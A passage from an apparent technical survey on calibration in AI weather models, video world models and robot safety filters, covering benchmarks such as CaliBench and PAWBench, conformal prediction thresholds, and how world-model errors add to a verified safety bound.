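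The 20 cyclones were also selected by outcome, which would favour a model that exaggerates every storm. The comparison largely avoids this bias because the networks trained on strong cyclones tended to underpredict strength and did no worse on weak storms.

Sun and colleagues separately trained five FourCastNet networks on data without strong cyclones, then ran each from 51 slightly different starting states to produce 255 forecasts of Hurricane Lee in 2023. All the forecasts kept the storm's pressure above 980 hPa. Treated as an ensemble, they gave a Category 5 storm zero probability, an error shared by all five networks. However, FourCastNet was not built to produce probabilities, so the experiment shows a failure to extrapolate and only suggests how a probabilistic model might be miscalibrated.

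Training examples from other regions helped if the physics was similar. Networks trained without strong cyclones from one basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic, but with those from other basins, still forecast many Category 5 storms in the missing basin. Low-pressure storms outside the tropics, which remained in all the training sets, did not help, probably because different processes drive them. Learning from similar weather elsewhere may explain why models cope with many local heat records, which can resemble hot weather in other regions.

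Sun and colleagues expect newer models to share the limitation, but they tested only FourCastNet, and only on cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluated probabilistic models whose training data included strong cyclones. FGN predicted storm locations better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 cyclones compared in 2025. But FGN and GenCast both tended to underestimate peak winds relative to the operational analysis, and their ensembles had calibration errors.

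One possible remedy is to add artificial storms to the training data. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to search for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) that would send it towards the US East Coast. The resulting storm followed a track like Hurricane Sandy's in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. Such storms are only as realistic as the model that generates them, and there are no observations of comparable storms to check them against.

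## Video world models and the odds of physical outcomes

A generated video of a rolling die has no real outcome to compare it with, but the odds are known, because a fair die shows each face one time in six. Two benchmarks from August 2026, CaliBench and PAWBench, use such known odds to test whether video generators produce each physical outcome as often as it occurs in reality.

### From one starting frame to a distribution

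The generators in these tests take a starting image and a text prompt, such as an instruction to roll the die, and produce a few seconds of video. Like GenCast, they typically refine random noise into their output, so new noise gives a different video. Developers call such a generator a world model when they use it to simulate the real world, for example to test driving software. The image is then the current state, the prompt is the action, and the video is one possible future.

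A single image doesn't show exactly how a die will leave the hand, so many futures are consistent with it. A calibrated world model should produce each of them as often as it would occur in reality. One video isn't enough to check this, because a model could generate flawless videos in which the die always lands on 1.

Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *CaliBench*, built nine scenes with known odds:

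- two Galton boards, one realistic and one animated, in which a ball bounces left or right off ten rows of pegs into one of 11 bins (24.6% of balls should land in the middle one)
- three scenes with equal odds of left and right: a ball at a fork, a person at a T-junction and a swinging double pendulum
- a six-sided die, a card drawn for its suit and a lottery machine with 20 balls
- a European roulette wheel, with odds of 18/37 each for red and black and 1/37 for green

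Each of six models generated 32 videos per scene, with only the random seed varied. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a vision-language model, labeled the outcome of each video three times, and the majority label was used. Its labels matched a person's on 152 of 162 videos, or 93.8%.

Some videos have no usable outcome, for instance because a second ball appears or the pendulum's rods bend. The readable share is the number of readable videos divided by 32. For the readable videos, the researchers measured the total variation distance between the observed shares $\hat{p}_i$ and the true probabilities $p_i$:

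$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i |\hat{p}_i - p_i|$$

The total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move for two distributions to match. If a die always shows the same face, that face's share is 5/6 too high and the other five are each 1/6 too low, so the distance is ½ × (5/6 + 5 × 1/6) = 5/6, or about 0.83. Even a fair die has an average distance of about 0.16 over 32 rolls, because chance leaves the counts uneven.

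### Six models on nine scenes

The table gives the range across the six models. The distances leave out models with three or fewer readable videos of a scene.

| Scene | Readable share | Distance from true odds | Models significantly miscalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galton board, realistic | 3–88% | 0.27–0.71 | 3 of 5 |
| Galton board, animated | 3–97% | 0.20–0.75 | 4 of 5 |
| Ball at a fork | 84–100% | 0.00–0.25 | 2 of 6 |
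| Person at a junction | 84–100% | 0.02–0.50 | 2 of 6 |
| Double pendulum | 0–9% | – | – |
| Die | 94–100% | 0.28–0.83 | 6 of 6 |
| Card suit | 3–91% | 0.50–0.58 | 4 of 4 |
| Lottery ball | 22–88% | 0.40–0.95 | 4 of 6 |
| Roulette colour | 22–97% | 0.11–0.47 | 3 of 6 |

For the last column, Sadeghi and colleagues simulated 50,000 sets of outcomes with the true odds and checked how often chance alone produced a mismatch as large as the observed one. After a correction for the number of tests, 28 of the 44 testable model-scene pairs were significantly miscalibrated. In the most extreme case, Veo 3.1 produced the same die face in all 32 videos, and its walker always turned the same way at the junction.

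No model was best in every scene. Runway Gen-4.5 came closest to the true odds on the animated Galton board, SeeDance-2.0 on the realistic board and the lottery, HappyHorse-1.0 at the fork, Cosmos3-Super at the junction and on the die, and Veo 3.1 on roulette.

The benchmark's overall score subtracts the distance expected from chance, counts every unreadable video as a full error and averages the nine scenes. A calibrated model with only readable videos would score about 0. SeeDance had the best score, 0.39, and Veo the worst, 0.65. Every model received nearly the maximum penalty on the pendulum scene, without which SeeDance would have scored 0.33.

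The ranking depends heavily on the unreadable videos. For four scenes (card, roulette, lottery and pendulum), Sadeghi and colleagues also calculated the scores as if every unreadable video had shown the outcome most favourable to the model. Runway's score fell from 0.48 to 0.08, which was the best of the six but still above the calibrated range's upper limit of about 0.04. That score still includes the penalty for unreadable videos in the other five scenes, so it does not prove on its own that Runway is miscalibrated. The die gives clearer evidence because at least 94% of each model's videos were readable, and all six models were significantly miscalibrated on it.

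*Introducing CaliBench* (Sadeghi, 2026) warns that a simulator that collapses onto the most likely outcome will hide the rare, dangerous events it was built to reveal. On the Galton boards, most models did put too many balls in the middle bin, but some models collapsed onto unlikely outcomes. Cosmos3-Super's roulette ball landed on green in 6 of 12 readable videos, although green has a 2.7% chance, and four other models also produced too much green. On the animated Galton board, SeeDance put far too many balls in the two leftmost bins, which together should catch about 1%. Developers therefore can't assume that a collapsed model will produce too many common outcomes rather than too many rare ones.

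### The starting image and the strength of guidance

Models tended to overproduce the faces 1 and 5, which are the ones shown in the starting image of the die. SeeDance's die landed on 1 in 56% of videos and on 2 in 3%. When the prompt asked for a 2, SeeDance produced it in three of five videos, so it can draw that face but rarely does so unprompted. HappyHorse never produced a 2, 3, 4 or 6 in 30 videos with a requested face, so it may be unable to draw those faces.

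Another cause is classifier-free guidance, a setting that makes a generator follow its prompt more closely. At each refinement step, the generator makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. According to *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), the method implicitly aims at a distribution proportional to

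$$p(x \mid c)^{\gamma} \, p(x)^{1-\gamma},$$

where $x$ is the output, $c$ the prompt and $\gamma$ the strength of the guidance. At a strength of 1, this is simply the model's own distribution given the prompt. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely without the prompt and have odds of 60 to 40 with it. At a strength of 6 the ratio becomes (60/40)⁶ ≈ 11.4, so the likelier outcome appears 92% of the time. Real samplers only roughly follow the formula. But Chen, Xu and Bu (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, likewise note that stronger guidance typically reduces diversity.

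Sadeghi and colleagues varied the strength for Cosmos3-Super on the die, again with 32 videos per setting.

| Guidance strength | Readable share | Distance from true odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 66% | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 78% | 0.17 |
| 3.0 | 97% | 0.34 |
| 4.5 | 100% | 0.26 |
| 6.0 (default) | 97% | 0.31 |
| 7.5 | 100% | 0.45 |
| 9.0 | 100% | 0.51 |

At the two weakest guidance settings, the distance was no larger than a fair die would give on average with so few readable videos. But 22% to 34% of the videos were unreadable, compared with at most 3% at the stronger settings. A developer who tunes the setting for clean videos will therefore tend to choose one that distorts the odds. The evidence covers one scene and one model, because the other five don't let users change the guidance strength.

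### Training on a single recorded future

Further training can have a similar effect. Developers often improve a video model's physics by rewarding videos that agree with a recording of what happened. CaliBench's scenes have many possible outcomes, but each recording shows only one. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation with real traffic, and *Comparing Each Generation with Independent Siblings Gives Video World Model Post-Training* (Li and Chen, 2026) shows why it matters for training.

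Suppose a falling cloth touches an object in 60% of real cases, and the model generates contact with probability $p$. A generated video matches a random recording on whether contact occurs with probability $0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$. This is highest at $p = 1$, so the reward favors generating contact every time.

Li and Chen generate several videos from the same starting frame and also penalise each one for agreeing with the others. If contact truly occurs 60% of the time and the model generates it with probability $p$, then in the simplest version the average reward is $0.6 - p$ for a contact video and $0.4 - (1-p)$ for a no-contact video. At $p = 0.9$, these rewards are −0.3 and +0.3, so training makes contact rarer in the generated videos. The two rewards are equal only when $p$ matches the true frequency of 0.6.

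The full method gives rare outcomes more weight. For a small Cosmos model, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of generated and simulated landing times of falling objects was 0.585 before the extra training, 0.329 after training with a standard reward for matching the recording, and 0.241 with the full method. The benefit hardly carried over to other kinds of scene. When the training left out falling objects, the model's CaliBench score was 0.598 with the full method, compared with 0.606 originally and 0.648 with the standard reward.

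### PAWBench

*PAWBENCH* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 50 scenarios, with 50 videos per scenario. In 25 scenarios, such as a coin toss or a spinning wheel, the odds follow from symmetry or counting. In the other 25, such as a bowling roll, the researchers could list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, so they counted how many appeared at least once. Gemini 3.5 Flash read the outcomes from the videos, and a scenario counted towards a model's result only if at least 20 of the 50 videos were readable.

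In the scenarios with known odds, the distance from the true odds averaged 0.312 across the models, ranging from 0.205 for Cosmos 3 Super to 0.431 for HappyHorse. Chance explains only a small part of this error, because the distance averaged just 0.083 in samples simulated from the true odds with the same numbers of readable videos, and 99% of the simulated averages were below 0.092.

Misreadings are a more serious concern than in CaliBench. The automated reader and a panel of people agreed on 722 (81.3%) of the 888 videos for which both gave a clear answer. If the reader were wrong on the other 18.7% and every mistake increased the distance, a calibrated model's average distance would still be at most about 0.27. This bound assumes the same error rate in all scenarios with known odds.

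In the other 25 scenarios, the models produced 42% to 72% of the possible outcomes on average. The missing outcomes are weaker evidence of a fault, because even a calibrated model would miss an outcome with a true probability of 1% in about 60% of 50-video samples. When Pu and colleagues doubled the number of videos, three of the four models they checked produced more of the possible outcomes, but the distances in the scenarios with known odds hardly changed.

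No current model is close to calibrated across scenes on either PAWBench or CaliBench, but the two benchmarks rank the models differently. Cosmos 3 Super had the lowest distance in PAWBench but the second-worst overall score in CaliBench. Much of the difference comes from unreadable videos, which CaliBench counts as errors and PAWBench leaves out of the distance. Cosmos was the best of the six models on CaliBench's die test, where all its videos were readable.

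Pu and colleagues also tried to correct the odds by writing a target outcome into each prompt, with the targets in the true proportions. This reduced MiniMax H3's average distance from 0.242 to 0.108 and also helped the other three models. However, the four models produced the requested outcome in only 38% to 58% of videos. The method also requires the user to know the odds in advance, but a world model is most useful when the odds are unknown. When GPT-5.5 chose the targets without being given the odds, the distance increased for all four models.

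### When the odds should change with the scene

Odds that are correct for one scene can be wrong for another that looks similar. Pu and colleagues trained copies of one model, Wan2.2, on videos of falling pencils, varying only how many fell left. They then tested each copy on an upright pencil, which should fall left half the time, and on a pencil already leaning left, which should always fall left.

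| Training videos falling left | Upright pencil falls left | Left-leaning pencil falls left |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 50% |
| 50% | 74% | 81% |
| 80% | 98% | 100% |
| *True odds* | *50%* | *100%* |

Adding left-falling examples shifted the predicted odds for both scenes in the same direction, so no mixture gave the right odds for both. Temperature scaling has a similar problem when two groups need opposite corrections.

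*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu et al., 2026) examindes scenes in which a small visible difference decides the outcome, such as a box resting just before or just past the point where it tips off a table. Eleven video models were given 300 pairs of nearly identical images with opposite outcomes. Half the pairs were simulated and half photographic, though many of the photographic ones were edited or synthetic. Among pairs with clear results, the models generated the same outcome for both images in 89% of the simulated pairs and 72% of the photographic ones. The best model got both images right in 18.3% of pairs, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

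The images contained enough information to do better, since a vision-language model that answered in words solved 87.3% of the photographic pairs, compared with 31.3% for the best video model. Luo and colleagues also moved objects gradually across the tipping point in four simulated tasks, but the share of videos in which the object fell or slid hardly changed for the three video models they tested this way. A model that tips half of all such boxes off the table could be calibrated over the whole set and still give the wrong odds for nearly every box.

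### What 32 videos can show

A miscalibrated model can still get a non-significant result in CaliBench. For scenes with two equally likely outcomes, a test on 32 videos reliably detects a distance of about 0.24 or more from an even split, and a distance of 0.24 corresponds to a split of 74 to 26. If a model showed a walker turning left in 70% of its videos, the test would miss the error about half the time. For the Galton boards, the reported threshold is 0.49 when the extra balls all land in the middle bin.

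A large distance can also be due to chance. Cosmos3-Super had a distance of 0.70 on the lottery, but only seven of its videos were readable. Seven draws can show at most seven of the 20 balls, so even a fair machine would have a distance of at least 0.65. The test found no significant error. Runway's distance of 0.20 on the animated Galton board was about what chance would produce, yet the result was significant, probably because a few balls landed in outer bins that should almost never catch one. The significance test gives such rare outcomes much more weight than the distance does.

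Employees of Odyssey, a company that builds world models, wrote CaliBench. Odyssey advertises its Odyssey-2 Max model with a physics score from a different benchmark, and all six models tested in CaliBench come from other companies. Odyssey could benefit from a test that makes its competitors look bad, but comparing the models with the true odds leaves little room for bias, and the team released its images, prompts and analysis code. PAWBench, from a separate group, also supports the main finding. CaliBench's ranking also depends on the choice of scenes and the penalty for unreadable videos, which involve more judgement.

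### Real traffic

A model's results on dice and roulette wheels may be a poor guide to how it handles roads or robots. Developers would need to know the odds in real scenes, but each recording shows only one outcome. Liu and colleagues solved this by combining many scenes. They gave eleven video models up to two seconds of footage from a car's front camera and generated 16 continuations with each model. They measured quantities such as the distance to the vehicle ahead four seconds later.

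If the 16 continuations follow the true distribution, the real outcome is equally likely to have any of the 17 ranks among all the values. It should therefore rank lowest or highest, outside the generated range, in 2/17 of cases (11.8%), whatever the odds in the particular scene. Across 200 scenes from US cities, the real outcome fell outside the generated range in 28% to 61% of cases, depending on the model. In one example, the vehicle ahead braked, but it did not brake in any of the 16 continuations from Orbis 2, the best-performing model.

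Measurement error is unlikely to explain the result. The same software measured real and generated videos, and when the researchers treated a generated video as the real one, the excess disappeared. They also chose the scenes using only information available at the last frame given to the models, so they did not select by outcome. Orbis 2's continuations were centred roughly correctly but were too similar to one another. Other models made systematic errors. Epona, for example, placed the vehicle ahead too far away.

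Overconfidence about physical outcomes therefore also occurs in real driving scenes, which matters for robots whose safety checks use a learned world model. But the driving test included none of CaliBench's six models, so it is unknown whether a good CaliBench score predicts good calibration in driving scenes. Two hundred scenes are also far too few to check how often a model generates a crash.

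## Robots whose safety check runs on a learned world model

A robot that works from camera images can use a learned world model to check each action before carrying it out. If the model predicts trouble, a backup controller takes over. This check depends on the model's predictions in dangerous situations, but its training data often lack such situations.

### How a latent safety filter works

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, build on a design called a latent safety filter. The robot's usual controller, which may be a trained network or a person, proposes an action, and the filter either allows or replaces it. Engineers build the filter in three steps:

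1. They train a world model on recorded runs. An encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and a second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.
2. They train a classifier to recognise latent states that are failures, such as a toppled tower. Its output $\ell(z)$ is negative for failures and positive otherwise.
3. They work out from which states the robot can no longer avoid failure, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

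The third step is a reachability calculation. It gives each latent state $z$ the value

$$V(z) = \min\Bigl\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a} V(z_a)\Bigr\},$$

where $z_a$ is the state that the world model predicts after action $a$. A negative value means that every available course of action ends in failure.

Suppose a car is too close to a wall to stop or turn. It has touched nothing yet, so $\ell$ is +1, but every action leads to a state with value −1, so the car's current state also has value −1. A second earlier, driving on would have led to a state with value −1, but steering away would have led to one with value +1. The earlier state therefore has value +1, and the filter would have to replace "drive on" with "steer away" at that point.

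There are too many latent states to calculate $V$ exactly, so a reinforcement learning algorithm approximates it by trying actions in futures that the world model predicts. When the robot is running, the filter predicts the state after the proposed action and allows the action if that state's value is above a small threshold. Otherwise the robot takes the action with the highest value.

### Unfamiliar dangers that look safe

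Seo and colleagues show how such a safety check can fail, using a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car had to avoid two zones, but the training data showed it entering only one of them. When the world model simulated driving into the other zone, the predicted car jumped to a safe position elsewhere. A safety filter trained on such predictions would not learn from them to keep the car out. Examining the predicted state doesn't reveal the error either, because it looks like a familiar state.

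In another test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle. The training data included 1,000 expert runs that kept well clear of it and only 50 random runs, a few of which hit it. The filter rated 30% of the unsafe states as safe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states, was 84%. Balanced accuracy rose to 97% with 500 random runs, so the main problem was missing data rather than the reachability calculation.

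### Treating uncertainty as failure

More data would be the simplest remedy, but collecting it means letting a robot fail in many different ways. Seo and colleagues instead train five small networks (ten for the car) to predict the next latent state, each starting from different random weights. As with ensembles of image classifiers, disagreement between the predictions is a sign of unfamiliar input.

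Each network predicts a bell-shaped distribution $\hat f_k$ over the next state, and the disagreement between $K$ networks is

$$u = H\Bigl(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \hat f_k\Bigr) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(\hat f_k),$$

where $H$ is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero. The outcome is then random, but the networks agree on how random it is. If each network predicts a narrow distribution in a different place, their mixture is much wider than any one of them and $u$ is large.

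The filter treats a state as a failure if $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. The reachability calculation replaces $\ell(z)$ with the smaller of $\ell(z)$ and $\kappa(\epsilon - u)$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. It then marks a state as unsafe if the robot can no longer avoid reaching either a known failure or a state where the networks disagree strongly.

### Setting a margin from held-out errors

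The threshold comes from split conformal prediction, a method that turns errors on held-out data into a margin. Suppose a world model predicts how far a block will slide, and its errors in nine held-out tests are 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.8, 2.2, 3.0 and 5.1 cm. With $n$ held-out errors and a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, the margin is the error with rank

$$\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest. For 80% coverage this is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth error is 3.0 cm. If the model predicts a slide of 20 cm, the interval is 17 to 23 cm.

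The method works because the next test's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10 among the ten errors. In eight of these ten cases, it is no larger than the eighth-smallest held-out error. This works for a model of any quality, though a poor model gets a wide margin. It requires every ordering of the ten errors to be equally likely, a condition called exchangeability. Independent tests under the same conditions satisfy it, but it fails if the first nine tests are on a wooden table and the tenth is on ice.

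Consecutive steps in a run depend on one another, so Seo and colleagues take one number from each run. For a simulated task with blocks, they used 100 held-out runs and found, for each run, the level of disagreement that 5% of its steps exceeded. They set the threshold at the 96th smallest of these levels. For a new run of the same kind, there is at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of the steps exceed the threshold.

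This guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it can't be used to predict how many unfamiliar dangers will exceed the threshold, because the held-out runs contain no examples of them. In a test where the car's training data lacked a danger zone, the calibrated filter rated 5% of unsafe states as safe. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased this to 56%, while lowering it by 0.3 made the filter reject 15% of safe states instead of 7%.

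The guaranteed percentage is also an average over the held-out sets an engineer might have collected, so the true percentage for any one set can be lower. In a task with a real robot arm, Seo and colleagues aimed for 90% but had only 30 held-out runs. With a set of that size, there is about a 4% chance that the true percentage is below 80%.

### Failure rates before and after

The table compares the plain filter with the uncertainty-aware one. In block plucking, a simulated arm must pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. In the Jenga test, a real arm replayed the commands from 50 runs in which a tower had collapsed.

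| Test | No filter | Plain filter | Uncertainty-aware filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, unsafe states rated safe | – | 30% | 5% |
| Car, failures from 181 difficult starts | – | 37% | 18% |
| Block plucking, failures | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Block plucking with varied blocks, failures | 52% | 49% | 22% |
| Jenga replays, failures | – | 82% | 8% |

Some of the improvement came from stopping the robot. In ordinary block plucking, the uncertainty-aware filter reduced failures by ten percentage points compared with the plain filter, but unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8% and successes only from 68% to 72%. With a different controller, the plain filter raised failures from 44% to 51%. The uncertainty-aware filter reduced them to 15% but left 28% of runs unfinished.

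Seo and colleagues chose Jenga runs that had ended in collapse, so the figures are not failure rates for normal use. These results can be used to compare the two filters on the same commands, but not to compare how often each filter interrupts a run that would have succeeded.

### A guarantee that misses one kind of hazard

Coverage that holds on average can be much lower for one kind of case, as it was for rare classes of images. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) found such a gap in a simulated maze where a ball had to avoid the walls and a block that changed position between runs. They used conformal prediction to set the safety filter's threshold so that the filter would accept only 2% of hazardous actions.

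The filter accepted 1.8% of all hazardous actions, as promised, but 15.3% of those that were hazardous only because of the block. These were a small minority, so they hardly affected the average. The errors arose because the encoder had learned to keep what helped predict the next latent state. The block was visible in the images, but the latent state contained almost no information about it. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 and accepting it in 116.

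A separate encoder trained only on safety labels retained information about the block. With the same 2% target, its filter accepted 2.9% of the block hazards. It also refused 16% of safe actions, compared with 30% for the world model's filter. A filter whose input lacks information about the block can meet its overall target only by refusing many safe actions elsewhere.

### When the robot's actions change

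Exchangeability can also fail because the robot behaves differently in use than it did during calibration. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) tested this with a world model and 192 recorded movements of a real robot arm. The model's errors tended to be larger for larger movements. The researchers drew calibration data that favoured small movements and test data that favoured large ones, and increased the difference in three steps without changing the model or the physics. Intervals with a 90% target covered 90.2% of outcomes without a shift, then 81.6%, 69.0% and finally 55.0%.

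Reweighting the calibration errors returned coverage under the strongest shift to 90.9%. If large movements are three times as common in use as in the calibration data, each held-out error from a large movement counts three times. The researchers estimated the weights with a classifier that distinguished the calibration movements from those in use. After weighting, the 500 calibration examples carried only as much information as 73 equally weighted ones. The experiment was a favourable case because the researchers created the shift themselves and gave the classifier the one feature that defined it.

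A safety filter causes this kind of shift because it replaces some of the controller's actions with recovery actions. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) notes that exchangeability can fail if the calibration runs contain none of these actions.

### Networks that agree on a wrong answer

Reweighting also assumes that the same action in the same state still has the same effect. Cao and Bansal broke this assumption by adding a slippery zone where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The images and actions resembled those in training, so disagreement among the ensemble networks stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle, even with the uncertainty-aware filter running.

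On a more complex simulated task with a robot arm, the same filter had the lowest failure rate when Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model, but here it classified too many states as unfamiliar, so the robot frequently stalled.

Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with the latent state that the encoder infers from the next image. It uses the errors from these comparisons to set a radius around the next prediction, then takes the lowest safety value within that radius. The filter adjusts the radius as the robot moves, with a target of one miss in five. This is similar to the running correction that Asch and colleagues applied to weather forecasts. The adjustment does not assume exchangeability, but Cao and Bansal also cap the radius using earlier runs, and the guarantee for the capped radius does assume it.

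In the slippery zone, the prediction errors rose at once and the filter steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal also tested delayed camera images on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. With the delay, their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best competing one. But their method reacts only after a prediction has gone wrong, so it may act too late if the accident is the first thing the model mispredicts. They also offer no formal safety guarantee.

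### Predicting the chance of staying safe

A filter gives a yes-or-no answer, while a calibrated probability would let an operator decide how much risk to accept. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025, revised March 2026), Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin use recent camera images to predict the chance that a robot will be safe a given number of frames later. To count as safe, a simulated racing car must be on the track, a simulated cart must keep a pole within six degrees of upright, and a small physical car called a Donkey Car must be in its lane.

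Some of the predictors predict safety directly from images. Others use a world model to forecast future latent states and then classify the forecast. The table shows a world-model predictor that compresses images into discrete codes. "Missed dangers" are unsafe situations that it predicted to be safe, which the paper calls false positives.

| Task | Frames ahead | F1 score | Missed dangers | ECE before recalibration | ECE after |
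|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 60 | 95% | 18% | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| Racing car | 120 | 89% | 27% | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Racing car | 180 | 79% | 36% | 0.052 | 0.000 |
| Cart and pole | 10 | 99% | 4% | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Cart and pole | 20 | 94% | 25% | 0.143 | 0.008 |
| Cart and pole | 30 | 88% | 28% | 0.259 | 0.011 |
| Donkey Car | 30 | 88% | 32% | 0.066 | 0.004 |
| Donkey Car | 60 | 84% | 35% | 0.123 | 0.074 |
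| Donkey Car | 90 | 77% | 42% | 0.221 | 0.146 |

Both missed dangers and false alarms lower the F1 score, but Mao and colleagues do not report a separate rate for false alarms. Missed dangers became more common at longer horizons in all three tasks. Recalibration on held-out data nearly eliminated the ECE in the two simulations, but on the physical car it became less effective as the horizon grew.

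For the racing car at 180 frames, the ECE is near zero, yet 36% of dangers are missed. Both can be true because a predictor that gives many situations an 80% chance of safety is calibrated if a fifth of them turn out unsafe, but a yes-or-no version would label them all safe. The probability is more useful here because an operator can slow the car whenever the chance of safety drops below, say, 95%.

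Mao and colleagues argue that forecasting with a world model works better at long horizons. This is true for missed dangers on the racing track, where the predictors with a world model missed 34% to 36% of dangers at 180 frames and the direct predictors missed 43% to 54%. In the other two tasks, neither group was consistently better at the longest horizon.

Some of the ECE figures for other predictors can't be right, because their squares exceed the reported Brier scores. For example, one direct predictor has an ECE of 0.739 on the cart and pole, which squares to 0.546, but a Brier score of 0.190. The predictor in the table doesn't have this problem.

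The researchers also used conformal prediction to put a margin around each probability. They sorted predictions into bins and estimated how far a bin's average prediction might be from the share of safe outcomes in that bin. With a 95% target, the margins covered 96% to 99% of the test errors. The average margin for the racing car was 0.09, so a predicted 80% would become about 71% to 89%. The margin applies to the average across a group of similar predictions, not to each situation in the group.

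### Forecasts as a source of shift

A world model can cause distribution shift even when the surroundings haven't changed, because its forecast images become blurred or distorted and the safety classifier that judges them was trained on real images. Mao and colleagues measured the share of missed dangers on ordinary images and on 500 strongly distorted forecasts per task.

| Task | Ordinary images | Distorted forecasts | Distorted forecasts after adaptation |
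|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 0.4% | 52.8% | 7.1% |
| Cart and pole | 0.5% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Donkey Car | 2.7% | 18.3% | 9.2% |

The adaptation in the last column needs no labels. It makes several altered copies of each image, such as by rotating it or changing its contrast, and adjusts the classifier so that its predictions on the copies become more consistent and more confident. This clearly reduced missed dangers on the racing track. However, rewarding confidence could make the remaining errors more overconfident, and Mao and colleagues do not report the ECE of the adapted classifiers.

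### Uncertainty further into the future

Errors usually accumulate when a model builds each prediction on the last, so its uncertainty should normally grow too. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found that uncertainty can fail to grow in Dreamer, the type of world model that Seo and colleagues use. They started 50-step imagined runs from unfamiliar states in simulated tasks such as running and balancing, and the runs tended to drift back towards states common in the training data. There the ensemble networks agreed again, although the real system would have been in a different state. Part of the evidence for this drift comes from two-dimensional maps of the latent states, which the researchers describe as observations rather than definitive findings.

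For a safety filter, disagreement must therefore exceed the threshold when an imagined run first enters unfamiliar states, because it may fall back below it a few steps later. The filter for the robot arm learned from imagined runs of up to 30 steps, which is long enough for such a drift to matter.

Wan, Gan and Zhan (2026), in *Learning to Be Uncertain*, address the problem during training. They train an ensemble on videos without recorded actions to predict frames at randomly chosen distances into the future. An extra term in the training objective encourages the variance of the predictions to grow with that distance. After further training on control tasks, the model outperformed earlier methods on three collections of simulated robot and movement tasks.

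Better control doesn't establish that the variance is calibrated. A calibrated variance matches the average squared error at each distance into the future, and it should not always grow with that distance. The position of a marble rolling in a bowl is hard to predict after one second but easy after a minute, when it will be lying at the bottom.

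## How calibration errors enter a verified safety bound

A robot's safety filter checks one action at a time, but a safety proof usually covers a whole trip or work shift, and small errors in the world model add up over that time. Engineers can calculate how far the true risk may exceed the proven bound if they know how large the errors are and how often the system encounters them.

### From one-step errors to the risk of a whole run

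Suppose a verifier proves that, in the world model, a policy causes harm within $H$ steps with probability at most $b$. For each situation and action, the model and the real world each have a distribution over what happens next. Let $e$ be the largest total variation distance between these two distributions in any situation the system reaches.

Now imagine running the model and the real system side by side from the same starting state. At most a share $e$ of the probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so a statistician can draw the two next states together in a way that makes them differ with probability at most $e$. While the runs agree, the policy receives the same observations and takes the same actions. The probability that they separate within $H$ steps is at most $He$. If they never separate, harm occurs in both or in neither, so

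$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{harm}) \;\le\; P_{\text{model}}(\text{harm}) + He \;\le\; b + He.$$

Over 100 steps, an error of 0.001 per step can add 0.1 to the proven risk. To keep the addition below 0.0001, the error per step must stay below one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar calculation in a footnote, where a world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step. A policy that provably meets its specification for $n$ steps should then meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which is about 90% for $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $n = 100$.

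Reinforcement learning researchers call such results simulation lemmas. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states one for rewards that accumulate over time, and Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use one for costs. Both lemmas average the one-step distance over the situations the policy visits in the model, so errors in situations it never visits there do not count. Tangri and Calliess add a term for differences between the real and simulated starting states.

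Adding $He$ assumes the worst case. A model that overstates every danger has a large $e$, but the true risk is lower than the proven one. Total variation distance also counts differences irrelevant to safety, such as the wrong cloud pattern above a road, and it treats a confident prediction that is one millimetre off as completely wrong. *SPiDR* (2025), a method for training robots in simulation, instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far the probability has to move.

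### Errors averaged over test data

Nobody can measure the error in every situation, so engineers usually know only an average $\bar{e}$ over test data. The system may visit situations in different proportions once it is in use. If $C$ is the largest ratio of visit frequency in use to visit frequency in the test data, the average error in use is at most $C\bar{e}$, and

$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{harm}) \;\le\; b + H\,C\,\bar{e}.$$

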